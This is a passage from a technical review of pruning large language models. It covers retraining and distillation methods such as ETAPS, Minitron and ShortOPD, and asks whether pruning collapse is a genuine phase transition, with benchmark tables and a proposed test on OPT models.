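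For LLaMA-2-7B at 90 per cent, the costs were:

| Method | Perplexity | Processors | Processor-hours | Memory for weights and training state (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 1,369 | 1 | 0.06 | 12.6 |
| Wanda, then LoRA | 43.7 | 1 | 2.32 | 12.9 |
| Wanda, then training all surviving weights | 31.3 | 2 | 5.12 | 103.7 |
| ELSA | 28.0 | 4 | 3.24 | 132.3 |
| ETAPS | 21.0 | 1 | 1.66 | 26.4 |

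ELSA finishes sooner, in 49 minutes, because it spreads the work over four processors. High sparsity also brings savings that 50 per cent sparsity does not. Randrianantenaina and colleagues cite a measurement in which specialised software ran a 90 per cent sparse LLaMA-2-7B with 2.5 times lower latency and 4.6 times less memory.

The ablations separate the effect of training from the effect of pruning in stages. At 90 per cent sparsity, staged pruning without correction gave a perplexity of 463. Letting the correction change 0.3 per cent of the weights reduced this to 20.7. Pruning in one step, followed by the same amount of training, gave 34.2, and four stages were enough to reach 22.0. Most of the recovery therefore comes from adjusting the remaining weights, and staging adds a smaller gain that matters only at high ratios. At 50 per cent sparsity, pruning in one step gave slightly lower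 perplexity than staged pruning (6.54 against 6.66).

### Does the steep part disappear or move?

Converting the LLaMA-2-7B results to loss shows how much each step of ten percentage points adds:

| Step | Wanda | SparseGPT | ELSA | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 60 to 70% | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 70 to 80% | 3.36 | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 80 to 90% | 1.07 | 2.44 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

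Under the 0.3 rule, the turning point moves only from 50 to 60 per cent. But the rule isn't much use here, because with ETAPS the loss rises smoothly, by 0.25 to 0.39 at every step after 60 per cent. In LLaMA-2-13B, the step from 60 to 70 per cent adds 0.299, just under the limit, so its turning point falls at 80 per cent. For LLaMA-2-7B on C4, the source of the training text, no step between 50 and 90 per cent reaches 0.3. The larger step after 60 per cent on Wikipedia may also be partly due to the set-up, since runs up to that ratio used eight stages and the deeper ones used 32.

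Pruning further doesn't cause a sudden collapse after retraining either, at least for this model when measured by perplexity. Perplexity is 28.6 with 95 per cent of the weights removed and 46.1 with 99 per cent removed.

Accuracy looks much worse. On seven multiple-choice tests where guessing would earn about 36 per cent on average, LLaMA-2-7B scored as follows:

| Sparsity | SparseGPT | ELSA | ETAPS |
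|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 70% | 41.7 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
| 80% | 32.5 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| 90% | 32.2 | 38.4 | 38.8 |

SparseGPT's model does no better than guessing at 80 per cent sparsity, and the retrained ETAPS model does little better than guessing at 90. Retraining therefore delays the loss of abilities by a little more than ten points of sparsity but does not prevent it, even though the retrained model's perplexity remains far below that of a one-shot model. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not test reasoning or open-ended writing. Pruned models tend to fail at both of these at lower sparsity than at multiple choice, so retraining could delay the loss by less on those tasks.

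### Pruning, then distilling

Structured pruning usually needs much longer retraining. The standard recipe comes from Nvidia's Minitron models. It ranks neurons and hidden dimensions by the size of their activations, or looks for layers whose removal does least harm, and deletes the lowest-ranked units. The pruned model (the student) then learns to copy the original (the teacher) by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)}$$

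summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Ordinary training gives the student only the one token that came next in the text. Distillation also gives it the probability that the teacher assigned to each alternative. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that this worked better than ordinary retraining for the same amount of compute.

In the same paper, a model pruned from 15 billion weights to 8 billion and then to 4 billion scored 12 per cent higher on MMLU than one pruned straight from 15 billion to 4 billion. Mistral has since adopted repeated pruning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a cascade in which each smaller model is made by pruning and distilling a larger one, with Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher throughout.

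In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to a Polish model with 11.04 billion parameters. They removed 10 of its 50 layers and 21 per cent of the neurons in the rest, cutting the parameter count by 33.4 per cent to 7.35 billion. Distillation used 8 million Polish and English text samples and took two to three days per candidate on 16 GPUs. They then trained the student further as an assistant, on data that included about 20 million instructions and dialogues.

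The finished model kept 90.1 per cent of the original's average score. It came closest to the original on a leaderboard of Polish language tasks, scoring 62.5 against 65.9, and did worst on translation, where it kept 80.8 per cent.

One rejected candidate had nearly the same overall pruning ratio. It lost 43 per cent of its neurons and no layers, which removed 34.2 per cent of its parameters, and its training became unstable early in distillation. Kinas and colleagues therefore have two models with about a third of their parameters pruned, one stable and one not, which is hard to reconcile with a critical ratio measured in parameters. They didn't distil more heavily pruned models, so their results can't show where the recipe stops working.

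The Minitron model with half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers does much worse than the original on GSM8K, as its UNICOMP score showed, even though Nvidia distilled it on about 94 billion tokens. After further tuning in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, it scored 23.9 per cent, about half the original's result.

### Training on the pruned model's own text

Distillation on existing text trains the pruned model on passages in which every earlier token is sensible, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including mistakes and loops. *ShortOPD*, from ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addresses this by having the pruned model write answers and the original model score every token of them. It also shortens the answers while most of them end in loops, which saves compute.

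The main experiment removed 9 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 88.1 | 89.4 | 75.0 |
| Pruned, no retraining | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.9 | 9.4 | 26.8 |
| Distillation on existing text | 29.3 | 9.6 | 29.3 |
| Distillation on its own text | 62.7 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| The same, three times as long | 72.7 | 55.2 | 54.3 |

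The advantage also holds when pruning narrows the model instead of shortening it. With 29.5 per cent of the parameters removed that way, the average score across eight writing tasks was 17 without retraining, 44 after distillation on existing text and 51 after distillation on the model's own text, compared with 75 for the dense model.

The ByteDance team argues that pruning makes correct answers less likely but does not erase the model's ability to produce them. With only four layers removed, the model solved 49 per cent of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 91 per cent at least once in 64 attempts. The dense model solved 88 per cent, but it had a single attempt, so the comparison favours the pruned model. On HumanEval, 64 attempts raised the pruned model's score only from 2.7 to 20.1 per cent.

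After nine layers were removed, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers among the model's own attempts, left GSM8K accuracy below 1 per cent because the model produced almost no correct answers to reward. Much of the accuracy that distillation restored must therefore have depended on the teacher model. Recovery also depended on the content of the practice prompts. Without mathematics prompts, GSM8K accuracy recovered to only 8.0 per cent, and without code prompts, HumanEval accuracy recovered to only 0.6 per cent.

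The team calls 25 per cent this model's critical point for recoverable compression, based on the shift from loops to incoherent text described earlier, which they observed before retraining. They report no retraining runs at deeper layer cuts, so the point at which recovery fails is still unknown.

### Choosing different parts for each token

Another way to avoid the damage is to keep the whole model and skip different parts of it for different tokens. *WIDE* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds small networks called routers, which select the groups of attention heads and neurons to run for each token. Training first adjusts only the routers, and LoRA can then tune the rest of the model.

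On Llama-3.1-8B, skipping half of the groups gave an average score of 61.8 per cent on seven multiple-choice tests after router training and 64.8 per cent after LoRA, compared with 71.6 per cent for the dense model. The best method that removed the same units for every token scored 53.1 and 54.6 per cent. Hu and colleagues also measured text generation up to 1.55 times as fast as the dense model's at 50 per cent.

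These percentages differ from pruning ratios because every weight stays in memory, and tokens that skip different groups may together use the whole model. The 50 per cent is also an average that counts attention and feed-forward blocks equally. The routers tend to skip more attention groups than feed-forward groups, and the feed-forward blocks hold most of the weights, so a token probably skips less than half of the weights. WIDE's accuracy falls steadily as the target rises, but its curve can't be compared directly with those for deleted neurons.

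### How much of a retrained model is the original?

Retraining makes a pruned model partly a new model. If training can rebuild an ability from new text, good accuracy at a high pruning ratio may show how well a small network learns and be only weak evidence of how much of the large one was redundant.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, measured this by training an 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens, pruning it by half and retraining it on 50 billion more. They compared it with networks of the same shape that started from random weights. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests:

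| What pruning removed | Pruned and retrained | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (Minitron) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Width (Minitron) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Width (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

Starting from inherited weights instead of random ones raises the score by 4 to 9 points when both networks train on the same 50 billion tokens. A network trained from random weights on all 250 billion tokens beats the Minitron versions and scores about a point below the version pruned by removing single weights. The advantage of inherited weights shrinks as the pruning ratio rises and is nearly gone at 81 per cent, so a retrained model's score at that ratio depends almost entirely on what a small network can learn from 50 billion tokens.

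The objection is weaker for ETAPS, which uses about 750 times less text and, at 90 per cent sparsity, alters only about 11 per cent of the surviving weights. That share rises to 21 per cent at 95 per cent sparsity and 71 per cent at 99 per cent, so the last part of that smooth curve depends largely on newly trained weights.

A control could test how much the original values contribute by keeping the final mask, shuffling the surviving weights within each matrix, and repeating the training on the same 67 million tokens. If perplexity at 90 per cent pruning were near 21, the mask and the training would explain the recovery. If it stayed in the hundreds or thousands, the surviving tenth of the weights would have to hold much of what the dense model had learned. Randrianantenaina and colleagues don't report this test in their ablations.

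## Tests for a phase transition in pruned networks

When LLaMA-2-7B was pruned in small steps with retraining between them, its loss rose gradually instead of steeply. This weakens the comparison some papers make between the collapse of a pruned language model and a phase transition, because a real transition might shift to a different pruning ratio but should not disappear when the pruning procedure improves. Physicists have tested for a phase transition more directly in small image classifiers, where thousands of pruning steps and many training runs are feasible.

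### What a physicist looks for

Percolation, a textbook example of a phase transition, resembles pruning. In one version, links between neighboring junctions on a very large square grid are removed at random. The control parameter, the quantity that the experimenter varies, is the share of links that remain, $p$. The order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases, is the share of junctions in the largest connected cluster. On an infinite grid, this share is zero when fewer than half of the links remain and positive when more than half do, so the critical value $p_c$ is 0.5.

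Just above that value, the order parameter follows a power law:

$$P \propto (p - p_c)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \tfrac{5}{36}$$

Doubling the distance from the critical point multiplies $P$ by about 1.1, whether the distance grows from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.01 to 0.02. Quite different systems can have the same exponents, and physicists say such systems belong to the same universality class.

In a finite grid, the chance that a connected path crosses the grid rises smoothly with $p$, over a range that shrinks in proportion to $L^{-3/4}$ as the grid's width $L$ grows. A grid 100 times as wide has a transition about 32 times as narrow. When plotted against $(p - p_c)L^{3/4}$ instead of $p$, the curves for all large grids coincide. Physicists call this "data collapse" (unrelated to the collapse of a model) and treat it as a central test for a phase transition.

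In first-order transitions, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps instead of following a power law. These transitions, too, become sharper as the system grows. *Phase Transitions in Image Denoising via Sparsely Coding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) applies this requirement to neural networks, using the number of neurons in a layer as the system's size. A steep curve from a single network isn't enough to meet the requirement, because many ordinary smooth functions are steep somewhere.

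### Pruning down to 1 per cent of the connections

Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, studied a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one. They trained each to sort images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) into ten classes. They then repeatedly deleted the connections with the smallest weights and retrained the rest, removing 0.02 per cent of the original connections in each of 5,000 steps.

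Besides accuracy, they tracked how evenly a network spreads its answers over the classes:

$$PE = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} f_i \log f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of test images that the network assigns to class $i$. A working network uses all ten classes about equally, which gives about log 10, or 2.30. A network that puts every image in the same class gives 0.

The fully connected network started at 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 86 per cent on KMNIST and lost little for most of the process. On MNIST it broke down with less than 1 per cent of its connections left. On KMNIST the decline began earlier and was more gradual, with a sharp collapse near 1.2 per cent. Pesce and colleagues fitted power laws to both measures:

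$$A \propto (p - p_c)^{\mu}, \qquad PE \propto (p - p_c)^{\theta}$$

where $p$ is the share of connections left. They describe the exponents as qualitatively consistent and suggest that the networks belong to one universality class. For the fully connected network on KMNIST, one of the four combinations, the fit failed because the measurements fluctuated too much to determine the exponents.

The fine grid is a strength, but the evidence for a transition is incomplete. The experiments use only one size of each architecture, so they don't show whether the break sharpens as the network grows. Only about 60 of the 5,000 steps fall below 1.2 per cent, the region where a power law has to hold. The formula for accuracy also reaches zero at the critical point, but guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, so a fit has to allow for that floor.

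It is also unclear whether this break closely resembles the collapse of a language model. Without retraining, the MNIST networks got worse quickly and the critical behaviour was hard to see, yet most language-model curves come from one-shot pruning. In the closest counterpart, Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B in stages and found no sudden jump in loss up to 99 per cent sparsity. That doesn't contradict the MNIST result, where the break comes only after 99 per cent of the connections have been removed.

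With so few connections left, the break may be close to literal percolation, in which no path connects input to output. But Pesce and colleagues found some sign that paths survived, since the networks' output probabilities were still not completely uniform after accuracy had reached its minimum.

Their last experiment shows that a pruned network's ability to learn depends on more than the share of connections that remain. They swapped the ends of pairs of connections in a pruned network, which changes which neurons are connected but not how many connections each neuron has. This network could still learn, though less well than the original. A network with equally many connections chosen at random could not. In the grid example, by contrast, links disappear at random and $p$ alone determines the state.

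### Removing neurons at random

Random removal avoids that complication, because the choice of neurons doesn't depend on what the network has learned. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley, 2026) uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each pass. Engineers normally apply dropout only during training, to prevent overfitting. Pan and colleagues also applied it during testing, and varied the training and testing rates separately. Each result is an average over 20 training runs, with 100 random sets of missing neurons per trained network.

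They trained the networks on between 10,000 and 60,000 MNIST digits and found that the test loss follows a power law in the number of training images, $N$:

$$\text{loss} \propto N^{\alpha}$$

The sign of $\alpha$ separates three phases, which they name after states of the brain:

| Phase | $\alpha$ | Effect of more training data | Dropout rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eumentia | negative | loss falls | low in both training and testing |
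| Dementia | positive | loss rises | low in training, high in testing |
| Amentia | about zero | almost none | high in training |

The dementia phase is the one that resembles over-pruning, since the network learns the task and then loses too many neurons to perform it. Surprisingly, more data makes such a network worse. This may be because a network trained on more data gives more confident answers and the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but the experiments don't test this.

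With 10 per cent dropout in training, the loss curves for different $N$ cross when about 60 per cent of the neurons are missing at test time. This crossing point depends on the dropout rate used in training. A network missing 70 per cent of its neurons can be in the dementia phase if it was trained with less than about 25 per cent dropout, and in the eumentia phase if it was trained with somewhat more.

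Pan and colleagues then tested for data collapse, with $N$ in the role of system size. They suspected a relative of the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, which occurs in some two-dimensional materials. As such a system approaches its critical point, the distance over which its parts influence one another grows faster than any power law. The transition then narrows only with the logarithm of the size, which gives the formula

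$$\text{loss} \approx f\Big((p - p_c)\,(\log N)^{1/\sigma}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the share of neurons missing at test time. The best fit has $p_c$ = 0.60 ± 0.02 and $\sigma$ = 0.8 ± 0.1. A standard BKT transition has $\sigma$ = 0.5.

The data can hardly confirm such slow narrowing. From 10,000 to 60,000 images, log $N$ rises from 9.2 to 11.0, so with $\sigma$ = 0.8 the transition should narrow by about 20 per cent. An ordinary power-law transition with an exponent $\nu$ of 8 or more also fits. At $\nu$ = 8, the width shrinks by a factor of $6^{1/8}$, or 1.25, which is the same 20 per cent. The BKT form fits somewhat better on average, but telling the two apart would take a much wider range of $N$.

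The fit is also poor in absolute terms. Its reduced chi-squared is 26.6 at best, whereas it would be about 1 if points deviated from the common curve only by their measurement error. Points typically lie about five times their error from the curve, although averaging over so many runs makes those errors very small.

A larger reservation is that $N$ counts training images, while size in a physicist's test is normally the number of interacting parts. Pan and colleagues did vary the networks, from 50 to 200 neurons per layer and from two to five hidden layers, and found all three phases each time. But the boundary that sharpened with width was between eumentia and amentia, which concerns whether a network can learn at all. They report that the boundary between eumentia and dementia, the one that matters for pruning, settles in position as depth increases.

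### Looser uses of the term

Papers on language models usually use "phase transition" in a weaker sense. *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) summarises a 2026 paper by Ma, Li and colleagues that puts the transition at 30 to 45 per cent for structured pruning and 55 to 65 per cent for unstructured pruning. Ranges this wide describe where various models and methods got worse. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the transition comes later in larger models, but its figures for this come from storing weights in two bits, not from pruning.

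Gupta proposes that each attention head has its own transition point, which comes earlier in heads that encode more varied features. The experiment on GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, didn't support this proposal. Across 384 heads, the measure of variety did not correlate significantly with the damage from deleting a head. Protecting the heads that scored highest gave a perplexity of 27.87, slightly worse than the 27.57 from pruning all heads equally. Gupta attributes these results to the model's small size and the use of perplexity as the metric.

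*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses the term "phase diagram" loosely, to describe how consistently one model with 0.6 billion weights answers the same question at different levels of sparsity. Consistency peaks at 32 per cent sparsity and declines beyond 45 per cent, with no critical point.

### Essential sparsity

Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier idea, "essential sparsity", in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*. They removed the smallest weights from a pre-trained model in one pass, then fine-tuned the remaining weights on a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. As they removed more weights, performance on the new task usually stayed level at first and then dropped sharply. In most models and tasks, they could remove 30 to 50 per cent of the weights without a significant loss.

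On the sentence task RTE, the drop came at about 60 per cent sparsity for BERT-base and 40 per cent for OPT-1.3B, which has roughly ten times as many weights. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the turning point depends on the task, not the model's size. The comparison shows that a bigger model doesn't always tolerate more pruning, but both figures come from the same task, so something about the model must matter too. BERT-base also tolerated more pruning than OPT-125M, a model of similar size, on every language task tested.

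The formal definition of essential sparsity is weaker than its description as a sharp drop. A model is at its essential sparsity if its score is within 1 per cent of the dense model's and removing a little more takes it below that limit. A score that falls in a straight line also crosses this limit. The limit is also tight for RTE, whose standard validation set has 277 examples, so 1 per cent is about three answers.

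They trained BERT-base for the same number of steps on between 60 and 100 per cent of a collection of books, and the versions trained on more text lost less when pruned. That goes against the idea that newer models are harder to prune because more training text leaves fewer redundant weights, though BERT-base is tiny and the largest data set was less than twice the size of the smallest.

*Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026) extends the idea to models that lose both weights and input tokens. On language-understanding tasks, performance fell by 10 per cent over the first 30 points of sparsity and by another 25 per cent over the next 30. The curve for language modelling had almost no bend, with performance falling roughly in a straight line after the first 10 points.

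### How a metric can create a break

A score can therefore change abruptly while the underlying damage grows evenly. Perplexity does this because it is the exponential of the loss.

Exact-match accuracy has a similar effect on long answers. Suppose that an answer takes 20 steps, that every step must be right, and that errors at different steps are independent. If $q$ is the accuracy per step, the model gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{20}$. The table compares this with a five-step answer:

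| Accuracy per step | 5-step answers right | 20-step answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 81.8% |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 12.2% |

Accuracy per step falls by four points and then by five. The score on five-step answers falls by about 18 points both times, which looks like a straight line. The score on 20-step answers falls by 46 points and then 24, which looks like a sudden drop followed by a gentler decline. The score falls to 50 per cent when accuracy per step reaches 87 per cent on the short answers and 97 per cent on the long ones, so tests with different answer lengths could place a "threshold" at different pruning ratios in the same model.

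This weakens claims that rely on one exact-match test, such as Siam and colleagues' threshold of 15 to 20 per cent for neurons.

A change can also be hard to see in some metrics. In the networks that Pan and colleagues trained, the loss curves crossed clearly, but accuracy, which doesn't reflect how confident an answer is, fell too gradually for them to locate a critical point.

### Cases where the loss itself accelerates

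The objection can't explain every break, because in many pruned models the loss itself speeds up, as it does in LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexities that Randrianantenaina and colleagues measured on two OPT models show the same thing. Converted to loss, each ten-point step in sparsity adds the following on Wikipedia text:

| Step | Wanda, OPT-125M | Wanda, OPT-1.3B | SparseGPT, OPT-125M | SparseGPT, OPT-1.3B | ETAPS, OPT-1.3B |
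|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 60 to 70% | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 70 to 80% | 1.69 | 3.32 | 2.19 | 2.95 | 0.37 |
| 80 to 90% | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.21 | 1.91 | 0.62 |

Pruning OPT-1.3B with Wanda from 70 to 80 per cent sparsity adds nine times as much loss as pruning it from 50 to 60 per cent. The loss measurement doesn't use an exponential scale or depend on a chain of answer steps, so neither explains the difference.

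These numbers also allow a crude test of whether the rise gets sharper in larger models. With Wanda, the steepest ten-point step accounts for 36 per cent of the total rise between 50 and 90 per cent sparsity in OPT-125M, and for 51 per cent in OPT-1.3B. With SparseGPT, the shares are 42 and 50 per cent. The larger OPT model therefore breaks more sharply, as a phase transition would predict. In LLaMA-2-7B, though, the shares are 49 per cent with Wanda and 46 per cent with SparseGPT, so the sharpening doesn't continue, at least across model families. Three models are too few, and ten-point steps too coarse, to settle whether the rise sharpens with size.

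Loss can also accelerate without a critical point. *Compression Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments with structured compression on eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The loss rose with the square of the compression ratio, while scores on downstream tasks fell linearly. Under a square law, if the first ten points of compression add one unit of loss, the step from 50 to 60 adds 11 units and the step from 60 to 70 adds 13, with no abrupt change at any ratio.

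### What a proper test on language models would need

Most language-model studies measure too few pruning ratios to show how sharp a transition is. Steps of five or ten percentage points are typical, and with ten-point steps a transition one point wide can look the same as one nine points wide. Some sweeps also end too early. *CoCurve* (2026) prunes six models, including one with 70 billion weights, but only from 10 to 50 per cent. It shades the perplexities judged too high for practical use, but that cutoff can't locate a critical point.

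Few studies compare enough sizes of one model to test for a phase transition. LLaMA-2 comes in only three sizes, and LLaMA-3 and Qwen differ from it in training data and vocabulary as well as size. OPT is older but better suited to the test, because Meta released it in nine sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights.

Repeated runs are even rarer. Near a continuous phase transition, the differences between runs should grow and peak at the critical point, which a single run can't show. Sun and colleagues found small differences between calibration samples, but at 50 per cent sparsity, where LLaMA-2-7B's curve is still fairly flat. Training a language model 20 times, as Pan and colleagues did with their small networks, would take far too much compute, but repeating the pruning with new calibration text takes little.

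A workable experiment would prune six OPT sizes with Wanda from 40 to 90 per cent sparsity in steps of one point, repeating each setting with ten different calibration samples. That makes 3,060 pruned models, none of which needs retraining. The analysis would measure the range of sparsity covered by the steep part of the loss curve for each size. It would then fit a critical ratio and an exponent to five of the sizes and use them to predict the curve of the sixth. If the steep part narrows as size increases and the prediction holds, that would be strong evidence for a phase transition. If its width stays the same from 125 million weights to 66 billion, the curve is steep but has no critical point.
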